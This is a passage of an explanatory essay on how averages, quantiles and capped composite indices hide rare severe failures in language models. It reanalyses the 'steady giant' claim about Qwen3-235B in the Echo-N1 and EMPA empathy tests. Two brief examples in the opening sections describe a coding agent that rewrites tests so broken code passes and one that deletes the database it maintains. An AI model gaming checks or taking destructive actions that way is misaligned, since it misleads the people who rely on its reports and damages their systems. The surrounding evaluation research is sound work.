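# Rare extreme failures in models that perform well on average: the "steady giant" problem

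## Average performance, rare collapse and the terms needed to discuss them

A large language model is an AI system that learns from text and can then hold conversations, write software and operate other programs. Developers judge these models mostly by their average score on a collection of test cases. A model with an excellent average can still, on rare occasions, fail in an extreme way. For example, a chatbot might start repeating one phrase and never stop, or a coding agent might delete the database it was supposed to maintain.

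Two models can have nearly the same average score even though one of them very occasionally goes badly wrong, and a tester may not be able to tell them apart. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) scored eleven models for social harm on 901 sensitive prompts, and two older models came close to this situation. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a mean of 0.46 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.45, where lower is better. On the worst 5% of prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 3.78 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 3.50, so the model with the slightly better mean had the slightly worse extremes. Abhishek and colleagues also report that some models with adjacent scores on this worst-5% measure remain statistically indistinguishable even with 901 prompts.

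The name "steady giant" comes from *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a report on an AI companion. The report used it for Qwen3-235B, a much larger model tested for comparison, after one of the model's thirty test dialogues diverged wildly.

### What a test records

A test case gives the model an input and a criterion for success, and each attempt at the case is a run. A run's *trajectory* is its full record, turn by turn or action by action. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the trajectory to include outputs, reasoning, intermediate results and every call to an outside tool. It distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. If a flight-booking agent ends a run by saying it has booked the flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

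An *evaluation set* is the finite set of cases on which developers test a model before judging it. An *aggregate score* is a single number that combines the results from all those cases, usually by averaging. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports average pass rates but notes that they show how often agents fail, not why. An agent that declines a task on safety grounds and an agent whose performance collapses halfway through each add one failure to the count.

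### How often and how bad

*Severity* is how bad a failure is, as distinct from whether it occurred. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately. The compliance score is the share of tasks on which an agent breaks none of its rules. The harm score covers only the tasks with a violation and weights each by its worst breach, with 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

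They then multiply the probability of a violation by its average severity, following a classical formula from risk analysis. The result can be the same for frequent minor violations and rare severe ones. An agent that commits a low-severity violation on 4% of tasks has an expected harm of 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, and an agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks has an expected harm of 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Someone who has to clean up after these agents would not regard them as equivalent. Rabanser and colleagues also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because a rare catastrophe would barely show when averaged with other qualities.

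The *tail* is the rare, most severe end of the distribution of a model's outcomes. Calculating its probability requires a measure of severity, a threshold and a distribution of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) defines the quantity of interest as the probability that severity meets or exceeds the threshold for a prompt drawn at random from a stated distribution. One of the paper's severity measures scores runaway repetition. It takes the fraction of a response's two-token sequences that are distinct (a token is a word or piece of a word), does the same for three- and four-token sequences, multiplies the three fractions and subtracts the product from 1. A response with no repeated sequences scores 0, and one that loops on a single fragment scores close to 1.

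A model's tail probability depends on the distribution of prompts. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

*Worst case* can mean two things. The worst observed case is the most severe outcome among the runs tested. The worst possible case is the most severe outcome the model could produce on any input within the agreed limits. The worst possible case is at least as bad as the worst observed one, but testing cannot show how much worse it might be.

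### What counts as a collapse

A *collapse* is a run in which a model's behaviour becomes disordered and stays that way. This definition excludes most errors, including some severe ones, such as a well-organised reply that gives the wrong dose of a drug. It also excludes coherent misbehaviour, in which a model competently pursues a wrong goal, as when a coding agent methodically rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes them.

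Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to put a number on part of this distinction. They ask a model the same question many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two components:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong answer. Variance is the part that comes from differences between attempts. *Error incoherence* is variance divided by total error, summed over the questions. It equals 0 when a model makes the same mistake every time and 1 when all of its error comes from inconsistency. Failures dominated by variance have been likened to industrial accidents, and failures dominated by bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

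Error incoherence is useful here, but it does not detect collapses, because it compares separate attempts, whereas a collapse is disorder within a single attempt. Suppose a model is set always to choose the likeliest next token, so that a given prompt always produces the same response. If that response is an endless loop, the model collapses every time, yet its error incoherence on that prompt is 0. A model that gives a different wrong answer on each attempt, in tidy prose, has high error incoherence but never collapses. Telling these cases apart requires examining the trajectories.

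### Twenty runs, summarised several ways

Suppose a model makes twenty runs, each scored by its loss, so higher is worse. Nineteen runs lose 1 point each, and one loses 41.

The *mean* is the total loss divided by the number of runs, 60 / 20 = 3, although no run lost close to 3 points. The *median* is the middle value when the losses are sorted by size, and it is 1. A *quantile* generalises the median. The 90% quantile is the smallest value such that at least 90% of the runs lost that much or less. It is also 1, because nineteen of the twenty runs (95%) lost no more than 1 point. The worst observed loss is 41.

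The *tail average* is the mean loss over a fixed worst fraction of outcomes. Its technical name is conditional value at risk (CVaR), and people in finance also call it expected shortfall. To compute it, put the n losses in order from the largest, L₁, to the smallest, Lₙ. Choose a fraction a, and let k be the number of runs in that fraction, a × n, rounded down if necessary. Then

tail average = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₖ) / k

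For the worst tenth of twenty runs, k is 2. The two largest losses are 41 and 1, and their average is 21.

A model that loses 3 points on every run makes a useful comparison.

| Summary | Nineteen runs lose 1, one loses 41 | Every run loses 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 3 |
| 90% quantile | 1 | 3 |
| Average of the worst tenth | 21 | 3 |
| Worst observed | 41 | 3 |

The means are equal. Anyone who chose by the median or the 90% quantile would pick the model with the disaster, and would still pick it if the disaster had been a 401-point loss, because neither number would change. The tail average, however, would rise from 21 to 201. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) similarly objects to quantiles as measures of financial risk because a quantile marks where the worst losses begin but does not reflect how large they are.

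They also pointed out that the shortcut of averaging every run at or beyond the quantile can give the wrong tail average. In the twenty-run example the quantile is 1 and every run lost at least 1, so the shortcut averages all twenty runs and returns 3, the ordinary mean. The error comes from ties, which are common when scores are whole numbers or simple passes and failures. Sorting the runs and averaging exactly the worst tenth avoids it. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) also gives a correction term, which makes the tail average here 3 + (3 − 1) × (1 / 0.1 − 1) = 21.

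The tail average still depends on the fraction of runs it covers, so it means little unless that fraction is given. For these runs, it is 41 over the worst twentieth, 11 over the worst fifth, and 3 again over all of them.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

If only the 41-point run counts as a failure, the model failed in one of twenty runs, an observed failure rate of 5%. The true rate is the share of failures in an unlimited number of runs of the same kind. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of this rate, and a confidence interval expresses the uncertainty.

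A 95% confidence interval is a range estimated from a sample of runs. If many testers each made twenty fresh runs and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is not the share of runs that will go well, and the interval does not measure severity.

The textbook recipe, which Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend for agent tests, is

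p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the observed rate and n the number of runs. With one failure in twenty it gives a range from about −5% to 15%, and a failure rate cannot be negative. With no failures in twenty it gives a range of zero width, as though the tester had proved the model perfect. The recipe relies on an approximation that works for large samples and moderate rates, and Mustahsan and colleagues themselves pass on a warning about its use on small benchmarks. An exact calculation for one failure in twenty independent runs gives a range from about 0.1% to 25%. The true rate could plausibly be one failure in four runs or one in eight hundred.

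### Variation across cases and across runs

Scores vary for two reasons. Some cases are harder than others, and a model can also give different answers to the same case on different occasions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the resulting uncertainties data noise and prediction noise; plainer names are case variation and run variation. They add up exactly:

total variance = variance of the case averages + average variance within a case

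On a test of ten cases, a brittle agent might always fail one case and never fail the other nine, while an erratic agent might fail at random on a tenth of its runs of each case. Both would have a failure rate of 10% and a total variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, but the brittle agent's variance would all lie between cases and the erratic agent's would all lie between runs of the same case. An engineer can reproduce the brittle agent's failure at will, and perhaps repair it or keep that kind of case away from the agent. The erratic agent's failures are equally likely on every case, so the engineer can't reproduce them at will or prevent them by withholding one kind of case.

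Mustahsan and colleagues report the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance that lies between cases. It is 1 for the brittle agent and 0 for the erratic one, and real agents fall in between. They ran GPT-4o, an older model, 64 times on each question in the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. The intraclass correlation was 0.304, so about 70% of the variation came from the model's inconsistency on the same question.

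The distinction also affects confidence intervals. If a tester runs the brittle agent 100 times on each of the ten cases, the textbook formula for 1,000 independent runs gives a standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, of about 1 percentage point. But the test includes only ten cases, so the standard error for performance on new cases is about 9.5 points. Repeating runs reduces the error from run variation but not the error from case variation.

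Readers therefore have to check which kind of variation a published interval covers. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics engineering tasks, gives a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.326 for one agent's mean score, computed by resampling three runs per task with the set of tasks held fixed. This narrow range covers how much the mean might vary if the agent attempted the same tasks again, but not how the agent would do on other tasks.

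Whether a rare collapse occurs at random or only on particular cases can determine whether a test finds it. A collapse that occurs in one run in a thousand overall might occur at random on any case, or every time on one case in a thousand and never on the rest. A tester who runs thirty randomly chosen cases once each has about a 3% chance of seeing it either way. Running the same thirty cases a hundred times each raises the chance to about 95% if the collapse occurs at random. If it occurs only on one case in a thousand, the chance stays at about 3%, because the extra runs add no new cases.

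## The "steady giant" observation: one divergent dialogue in thirty

The test behind the "steady giant" label had thirty cases, each run once. Zhang and colleagues work at NatureSelect, a start-up that builds AI companions, and their report is mainly about Echo-N1, a companion model they trained from the fairly small Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-235B is an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

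### How the test works

In an earlier test, the team gave each model fifteen turns of a human-written conversation and asked it to write the sixteenth. Because models could imitate a suitable style from the history, the team built a second test in which the conversation starts with no history and develops as the model replies. Unlike a test of single replies, it can also detect a dialogue going off course.

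Three AI agents run the test. The actor plays a person in distress, with a biography, a personality and a problem, and cannot see the scoring rules. The director never speaks in the dialogue but steers it, for example by releasing a memory, introducing a plot twist or instructing the actor to become more defensive. The judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scores the replies of the model under test. The team later published the test under the name EMPA. In *MICA*, a later paper from the same company, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) note that Gemini also plays the actor and the director in EMPA.

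The judge's scores move a point through a space with three axes. The cognitive axis tracks whether the person feels understood, the affective axis whether they feel that someone shares their emotions, and the proactive axis whether they feel able to act. The origin represents psychological balance, and the person starts some distance from it, on the negative side.

Each reply becomes a vector with one component per axis. The judge looks for progress and regression separately on every axis, quotes its evidence and matches it to a list of described behaviours, and a fixed rule turns the matches into numbers. Then

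new state = old state + reply vector

The useful part of a reply is the part that points towards the origin:

effective energy = length of the reply vector × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the reply vector and the line from the person's current state to the origin. A reply aimed straight at the origin counts in full, one at right angles counts as zero, and one that points away counts as negative.

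A person who starts at (−20, −20, −16) is 32.5 units from the origin, about average for this test. EMPA's scoring key gives 1 or 3 points for progress on an axis and subtracts 2 for a mild regression and 4 or 5 for a severe one. A perceptive reply might score (1, 3, 0), moving the person to (−19, −17, −16), 30.1 units away. A reply that misses the point and blames the person for being upset might score (−2, −5, 0), moving them to (−22, −25, −16), 36.9 units away. The bad reply moves the person nearly twice as far as the good one, in the wrong direction. The team chose this asymmetry deliberately because damaged trust is, in its view, hard to rebuild, but it also means that a failing dialogue can end up far from the origin.

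The condition for success has three parts:

success = (average cos θ above a threshold OR final distance below a threshold) AND total effective energy above a threshold

A model can succeed by bringing the person close to balance, or by pushing consistently in the right direction even if the person is still far from balance. In both cases it must also have done enough work, so a model that is merely polite does not succeed just because the simulated person happens to cheer up.

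Dialogues last between 12 and 45 turns. According to an appendix to *MICA*, a dialogue ends in failure if it reaches 45 turns without success or if five turns in a row make the person's state worse.

### Thirty cases and six models

The team generated more than 500 profiles and selected thirty. Each axis is the main focus of ten cases, and five cases come from each of six areas of life, such as health, career and personal values. The team measured difficulty by the starting distance from the origin, which averaged 32.3 over the full collection with a standard deviation of 4.5. Of the thirty cases, five are "extreme" (more than one standard deviation above the average), eleven are "hard" (above the average by less than that), ten are "medium" (up to one standard deviation below it) and four are "easy".

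Zhang and colleagues describe this sample as deliberately skewed towards difficult cases and call it a stress test, but it is not much harder than the collection it came from. If difficulty follows a bell curve, thirty cases picked at random would include, on average, about five extreme, ten hard, ten medium and five easy ones. The profiles may well be demanding, though, since half of the thirty simulated people have a high "empathy threshold", which makes them hard to win over.

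A composite index combines the quality of the outcome (40%), the stability of the process (40%) and its efficiency (20%). It counts a negative energy total as zero, so on that measure a disastrous dialogue scores no lower than a useless one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.73 and Qwen3-235B 89.58. The other models were Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI; Doubao 1.5 Character, a commercial role-playing model; Echo-N1; and Qwen3-32B, from which the team had trained Echo-N1.

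| Model | Composite index | Successes in 30 cases | Failures at the 45-turn limit | Result on case script_011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.73 | 28 | 2 | Success after 22 turns |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.58 | 29 | 1 | Failure after 45 turns |
| Kimi K2 | 86.20 | 27 | 2 | Failure after 32 turns |
| Echo-N1 | 72.57 | 17 | 9 | Failure after 33 turns |
| Doubao 1.5 Character | 30.24 | 4 | 3 | Failure after 12 turns |
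| Qwen3-32B | 14.77 | 0 | 0 | Failure after 12 turns |

The success counts are tallied from the report's case-by-case table. For Echo-N1, the table shows 17 successes, but the text gives 14, or 46.7%. The text and table agree that Doubao succeeded four times and Qwen3-32B failed every time, so the mismatch seems to affect only the team's own model. It is unclear from the report which number is right.

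Zhang and colleagues' *MICA* results raise a bigger doubt. *MICA* reports 27 passes for Gemini instead of 28, a trivial difference. But it reports 19 passes and a score of 68.9 for the untrained Qwen3-32B, which had no passes and a score of 14.8 in the Echo-N1 report. Even the smaller Qwen3-14B passes 12 cases in *MICA*. The paper does not explain the change. Something in the set-up probably differed, perhaps the instructions to the model or whether it reasoned before replying. If a change of that sort can turn 0 successes into 19, a model's results on this test depend partly on how the testers ran it. There is no second measurement to check Qwen3-235B's 29 successes against.

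### The divergent path

Zhang and colleagues drew each dialogue as a path through the three-dimensional space, with successes in green and failures in red. Most of Qwen3-235B's green paths ran fairly straight towards the region where the person feels both understood and supported. One red path instead went far in the negative cognitive direction, which they associate with preaching at the user, and moved sharply in both directions along the affective axis.

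They see this path as a "black swan", a rare and severe event that ordinary performance doesn't predict. They describe the model as efficient and stable almost all the time, but say its strategy "may completely collapse" under some trigger, "possibly certain patterns of user confrontation". They extend the warning to very large models in general, reasoning that a powerful model does more damage once it loses control.

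The plot does not label the divergent red path with a case number, but Qwen3-235B fails only once in the case table, on script_011, so the path is very probably that dialogue. This inference assumes that the plot and the table describe the same runs.

If it is right, the case is worth examining. Script_011 is one of the five extreme cases. It concerns health, and the simulated person has a high need for both emotional support and encouragement to act. Five of the six models failed it, including Qwen3-235B, and only Gemini succeeded. No other case had as many failures, and it was the only one Qwen3-235B failed. There were only two of the thirty cases on which Kimi K2, Echo-N1, Doubao and Qwen3-32B all failed, so a random failure would have had a one in fifteen chance of being on one of them. This is weak evidence that the difficulty of the case contributed to Qwen3-235B's failure.

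Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-235B succeeded on the other four extreme cases in 14 to 22 turns. One of these was script_349, the other case that those four models failed.

The guess about confrontation fits the case badly because the simulated person in script_011 has a low empathy threshold, the test's measure of how guarded a person is. A confrontation might still have developed during the dialogue, since the director can tell the actor to become more defensive when the scores are poor. But then the test would be part of the trigger. After a weak reply made the person more defensive, it would be harder for the model to reply well, and the dialogue could keep getting worse without any sudden change in the model.

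### How far the length of the run explains it

Qwen3-235B's dialogue on script_011 lasted 45 turns. Its 29 successful dialogues had a median length of 15 turns, and the longest took 37. On the same case, Doubao and Qwen3-32B had failed by turn 12, Kimi K2 by turn 32 and Echo-N1 by turn 33. Each reply adds a vector to the last position, so the position can drift further in a longer dialogue.

The size of this effect depends on how the path moves. If its steps are random, its distance from the start is typically proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so 45 turns would carry it about 1.9 times as far as 12 turns and about 1.2 times as far as 32. If it drifts steadily in one direction, the ratios would be 3.75 and 1.4. The extra length could therefore make Qwen3-235B's failure look much more dramatic than Doubao's, but only modestly more dramatic than Kimi K2's.

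The dialogue lengths also give some support to the team's reading. Seventeen of the 180 dialogues ran to the 45-turn limit: nine by Echo-N1, three by Doubao, two each by Gemini and Kimi K2, and one by Qwen3-235B. Zhang and colleagues describe only one of these as a catastrophic loss of control. If length alone produced such paths, Echo-N1 should have had several. So unless the team overlooked similar paths in the other plots, something about this dialogue was unusual.

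If the rule in *MICA* already applied, five turns in a row that worsened the person's state would have ended Qwen3-235B's dialogue, at least from turn 12 onwards. Its bad turns must therefore have been interspersed with neutral or good ones. This fits the erratic movement on the affective axis and suggests prolonged wandering more than continuous decline. Kimi K2's dialogue has the stop code F-DC in the table, while runs that reached the limit have F-TO. The report does not define the codes, but F-DC probably marks the five-turn rule. If so, Kimi K2 deteriorated more consistently, and the rule ended its dialogue before its trajectory could grow longer.

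### What the judge could have got wrong

The path records the judge's scores, not what Qwen3-235B wrote, and Zhang and colleagues do not print the dialogue. If the model collapsed, the text would show repetition, contradiction or replies that ignore the user. Forty-five turns of fluent, well-organised lecturing could also produce a terrible path, but that would be a different kind of failure. The team mentions preaching, so this remains possible.

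The judge's reliability also matters. The EMPA team tested the scoring by replacing 98 replies with deliberately hollow ones, such as motivational slogans and strings of psychological jargon. The score fell in 80 of the 98 pairs, stayed about the same in 3 and rose in 15. That is respectable for a subjective task, but many such errors could enter the running total over a 45-turn dialogue. The team also tried human raters, who had to answer as though they were the simulated person. The raters disagreed so much that the team did not use their scores as a standard for checking the judge's finer distinctions.

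Gemini also judged the evaluation it was taking part in, and it was the only model to pass script_011. A model might favour replies that resemble its own, or might do better with a simulated person played by a copy of itself. Gemini's overall record does not suggest a strong bias, since it failed two cases that both Qwen3-235B and the much weaker Echo-N1 passed. Still, its success on script_011 is poor evidence that a good model would have handled the case.

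A second set of scores in the Echo-N1 report may cast more doubt on the severity of the failure. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) reviewed the full dialogues for naturalness, pacing and depth, on a scale of 0 to 100. Qwen3-235B averaged 81.92 with a standard deviation of 1.65, the smallest of the six models. The report does not define the standard deviation. If it measures the spread across the thirty dialogues, no dialogue's score can be further from the mean than 1.65 × √29 = 8.9 points. The panel then gave even the divergent dialogue at least 73, close to Echo-N1's average of 75, and would probably not have scored a catastrophic failure that high. If the standard deviation instead measures disagreement among the four reviewers, this limit does not apply to script_011.

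The judge could also have erred in the other direction, by passing dialogues that contained disordered text. While building Echo-N1, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini whether a human or a machine had written a passage that breaks down into "you, you, you". Gemini classified it as human-written with a confidence of 95 and attributed the breakdown to a natural overflow of emotion. The task and instructions differed from those in the dialogue test, but Qwen3-235B's 29 successes still do not prove that those dialogues were free of disordered text.

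Rerunning script_011 would help to distinguish a fault in the model from an accident of the simulation, but the Echo-N1 report includes no repeated runs. The closest substitute is in *MICA*, where Zhang and colleagues average their results over three random seeds. The number of passes for their trained versions of Qwen3-32B had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.8, so totals on this test seem fairly repeatable when the set-up stays the same. However, the averages do not show whether the same cases fail each time, so they cannot settle whether script_011 would fail again.

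### Whether size had anything to do with it

The warning about very large models has the least support. Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, more than four times as many as Qwen3-235B. It failed three cases, including script_011, but Zhang and colleagues describe its paths as highly convergent and its sense of direction as extremely stable. Google has not published the size of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team also reports "cliff-like" drops on particular cases for Echo-N1, which is at the small end of the range with 32 billion parameters. Even if the pattern were clearer, six models from different developers, with different training, could not isolate the effect of size.

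Even apart from its one bad dialogue, Qwen3-235B was not especially steady. Its stability score was 81.5, against 89.7 for Gemini and 81.3 for Kimi K2. The score averages three measures, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and one dialogue in thirty can shift it by at most 3.3 points. Qwen3-235B trailed Gemini by 5 to 11.5 points on the three measures, so most of the overall gap must come from the other 29 dialogues, in which it more often gave replies that set the person back a little before it succeeded. Its advantage was speed, with an efficiency score of 81.6 to Gemini's 69.7.

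The descriptions of the plots are also rather loose. Qwen3-235B's moves along the proactive axis are "balanced and moderate" in the passage on that model, but in the later passage on Gemini, Qwen3-235B is an example of aggressive intervention on the same axis.

### What one dialogue in thirty can establish

If script_011 was a genuine collapse, the observed rate is one in thirty dialogues, or 3.3%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 0.1% to 17%. Qwen3-235B could therefore collapse in anywhere from one in roughly 1,200 dialogues to one in six. An operator might reasonably accept the lower rate in a film-recommendation bot, but the higher rate would be unacceptable in a service for distressed people.

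Having no collapses in thirty dialogues does not show that a model is safer than Qwen3-235B. A model with a true collapse rate of 9.5% would still have none in thirty dialogues 5% of the time, so a clean record is compatible with any rate up to about 9.5%. That range covers more than half of Qwen3-235B's interval. If Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2 were equally prone to collapse and there was one collapse among their sixty dialogues, it was equally likely to occur in either model.

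The counts of ordinary failures are hardly more informative at the top of the ranking. Qwen3-235B failed one case and Kimi K2 failed three. If two equally good models had four failures between them, the split would be at least that uneven about 61% of the time.

The team also chose its example after seeing the results. They examined plots of six models, 180 dialogues in all, and commented on whatever stood out. If every model had the same 1% chance of a divergent path in each dialogue, the set would have an 84% chance of containing at least one, and whichever model produced it would look like the one with the hidden flaw.

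One collapse still shows that a model can collapse, if the record is sound. But it does not give a usable estimate of how often that happens, and it cannot link the collapse to a cause such as confrontation or size.

### The follow-up

In March 2026 the team published the test as the EMPA benchmark, with thirty cases chosen in the same way and more models. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since used EMPA alongside SentientBench and EQBench3, two other tests of emotional skill. It describes EMPA's index as summarizing whether a dialogue improves the simulated person's state while the support stays coherent and stable.

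Qwen3-235B's scores on all nine component measures match the Echo-N1 figures after rounding, so the team evidently reused the old results, but EMPA interprets them differently. It groups the model with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and three others as "Safe Stagnators", which reach good outcomes slowly because they keep validating the person's feelings without moving on. EMPA describes this group's paths as coherent, with long oscillations, and does not mention a runaway dialogue. The new label fits Qwen3-235B no better than the old one did, since more than half of the model's successful dialogues ended within 15 turns, when the minimum was 12.

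The team now leans the other way on size. They observe that Qwen3-235B holds up on some hard cases where other open models do badly, and suggest that greater scale may act as a buffer by helping a model infer what a person needs without being told. They have used the same scores from the same model to support both a warning about scale and a hypothesis in its favour. The evidence for this hypothesis is about as thin as the evidence for the black swan, because both rest on comparing a handful of models that differ in many ways besides size.

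Newer models lead the EMPA ranking, with Claude Opus 4.6 at 107.2, Gemini 3 Pro at 99.8 and GPT-5.2 Pro at 97.6. The team reports that these models fail rarely and end close to the target when they do, which it takes as a sign of near misses rather than collapse. This is encouraging, but the sample is again small, at thirty dialogues per model. Ninety dialogues without a collapse are compatible with a shared collapse rate of up to about 3.3%, almost exactly the one in thirty observed for Qwen3-235B, the "steady giant". The real upper limit is higher because all three models faced the same thirty cases.

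## Why equal averages can hide different tails

Qwen3-235B finished only 1.15 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in the Echo-N1 test despite its divergent dialogue, partly because a single case has a limited effect on an average. In a mean over N cases, a case that loses d points lowers the mean by d/N. On a scale from 0 to 100, one case can therefore lower a mean of 30 cases by at most 3.3 points and a mean of 1,000 cases by at most 0.1.

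A longer test doesn't make collapses much easier to detect from the mean, because it adds ordinary cases along with the collapses. If a model collapses in a fraction p of its runs and loses d points each time, its expected mean falls by p × d, regardless of the number of cases. Suppose a model's ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and it loses 80 points in one run in a thousand. Its expected mean falls by 0.08 points. On a test of 1,000 cases, the standard error of the mean is about 0.33 points, or four times that drop. Reducing the standard error to half the drop would take about 66,000 cases. Those cases would include about 66 collapses, and anyone reading the transcripts would have noticed the collapses long before the test ended.

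### Pass rates, trimmed means and lost runs

A pass rate doesn't measure how severe each failure is. Qwen3-235B had the highest pass rate in the Echo-N1 test because its one divergent dialogue counted as one failure, while Gemini's two dialogues that ran out of time counted as two.

Some summary statistics are designed to discard extreme results. The interquartile mean averages the runs left after dropping the worst quarter and the best quarter. Agarwal and colleagues recommended it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for agents that learn by trial and error, usually to play games. Training such an agent takes a lot of computation, so researchers often have only a few runs per game, and one outlier can decide a comparison. The interquartile mean resists outliers better than the mean does. It also gives much narrower confidence intervals than the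 median, so researchers can detect a real improvement with far fewer runs.

Defenders of the interquartile mean often have lucky outliers in mind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses it for Atari games because a few unusually high scores can inflate the average and overstate what an agent typically does. But the interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of scores as well as the highest, so it removes collapses too. In the earlier example of twenty runs, dropping the five worst and the five best removes the 41-point loss and leaves an interquartile mean of 1, which would be the same if five of the twenty runs had been disasters.

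The choice of summary statistic can change a method's ranking. *SUN* (2026) compares methods that train agents to explore, partly in simulated mazes. One version of its own method ranks second by the interquartile mean but fifth by the median, because some of its runs collapse in the two hardest mazes and the interquartile mean trims them away. A median of individual runs would normally ignore a few collapses too, but the paper probably took the median of each environment's average, as is common in the field, and those averages include the collapsed runs. The paper still defends the interquartile mean as a summary of typical performance, which is a reasonable use of it.

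Patterson and colleagues object to this use of trimming in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They tested the learning algorithm DQN and saw rare catastrophic failures in nearly every environment. In one simple grid world, some DQN agents got stuck in a corner in every episode and never learned to find the goal. They argue that removing those agents would only hide a shortcoming of the algorithm. They accept the interquartile mean for comparisons across large collections of games, where trivial and impossible games would otherwise distort the result.

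Plotting the full distribution can avoid the choice between a noisy mean and a trimmed one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the performance profile, a curve that gives the share of scores at or above each threshold. If we plot losses instead of scores, the curve for the twenty runs would drop from 100% to 5% just above 1 and stay there until 41, showing both the single bad run and the size of its loss.

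Averages can also hide collapses when they leave out runs that never finished. Du and Chen (2026), in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*, studied models that simulate an environment one step at a time, which are not language models. One unconstrained model predicted single steps better than the constrained models, but only 14% to 94% of its long simulations survived, while all of theirs did. Du and Chen caution that error figures calculated from the surviving simulations describe only those simulations. The same problem would affect a benchmark that dropped crashed or unreadable runs before averaging.

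### How the EMPA index limits the cost of a failure

The composite index in the Echo-N1 test contains a less obvious kind of trimming. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *EMPA*, give the formulas. They score every dialogue on nine measures, average each measure over the thirty cases and then combine the averages. Two of the nine formulas are

energy score = 100 × max(0, total effective energy) / starting distance

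distance score = 50 × (1 + relative improvement), limited to the range 0 to 100

Relative improvement is the reduction in a person's distance from psychological balance, divided by their starting distance. It is 1 if the person reaches balance, 0 if they end as far away as they began, and −1 if they end twice as far away. The other measures have similar limits.

| Measure | Weight in the index | Scores zero when | Can exceed 100 |
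|---|---|---|---|
| Distance improvement | 13.3% | The person ends at least twice as far away as at the start | No |
| Total effective energy | 13.3% | The total is zero or negative | Yes |
| Net score over the three axes | 13.3% | The total is zero or negative | Yes |
| Energy per turn | 6.7% | The average is zero or negative | Yes |
| Average effective projection | 6.7% | The average is zero or negative | Yes |
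| Path directness | 6.7% | The path is at least three times as long as the straight line between its ends | No |
| Share of turns that help | 13.3% | No turn helps | No |
| Average alignment | 13.3% | Every reply points directly away from balance | No |
| Average penalty | 13.3% | Penalties average 3 or more per turn | No |

Suppose two people each start 32 units from balance, and one ends 64 units away and the other 150. Both dialogues score zero on the first five measures. The other four depend on how consistently the replies point the wrong way, how much the path winds and how harsh the penalties are, up to a limit. None of them measures how far from balance the person ended up, so past a certain point, a worse collapse doesn't lower the model's score any further.

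The limits apply to each dialogue's score before averaging, and four of the measures have a minimum but no maximum. A model that did twice the required work in one dialogue and an equal amount of damage in the next would get energy scores of 200 and 0. Its average would be 100, the same as for a model that did exactly the required work in both.

The path measure can give a high score to a dialogue that moves straight in the wrong direction. Qwen3-8B, the lowest-ranked model in EMPA, scores 85.0 for path directness, higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 81.4. Qwen3-8B's energy score is zero, but path directness contributes nearly half of its index of 12.2.

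The published figures don't include an index for Qwen3-235B's failed case. If that case scored zero, the other 29 must have averaged 89.58 × 30 / 29 = 92.7, so the failure lowered the index by 3.1 points. That average is higher than Gemini's 90.73, but the comparison favors Qwen3-235B because it excludes that model's failure and includes Gemini's two. If Gemini's failures also scored zero, its 28 successes averaged 97.2.

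The final index barely separates an ordinary failure from the worst possible one. A useless dialogue, in which good and bad replies cancel out and the person ends where they began, would score about 33 with no penalties. The worst possible dialogue would still score above zero, because a dialogue scores zero for alignment only if every reply points directly away from balance, and that straight path earns full marks for directness. The difference between the two dialogues is therefore worth less than 33 / 30 = 1.1 points in the final index, and 1.1 points is about the gap between Gemini and Qwen3-235B.

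In the Echo-N1 report, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the results as one absolute ranking. For crisis intervention, they suggest giving the stability measures a very high weight. That would penalize frequent small setbacks more heavily, but it could not show how large a collapse was, because the limits apply before the weights do.

Time limits can have a similar effect. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on a task in which a car must climb out of a valley, and cut off episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. With the shorter limits, the worst runs could not become very bad, so the algorithm looked better on average and more consistent. EMPA's rules for ending a dialogue also limit how much damage a test can record.

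### Similar error rates, different severities

Testing whether real models with similar averages have different tails requires grading errors by severity. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) put 10,000 factual questions to 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. (This Wang is an independent researcher, not the author of *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.) The questions cover eight subjects, including law, biology and finance. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A correct answer scores 0, the wrong year for a major event 2, and an invented statute or court case 4.

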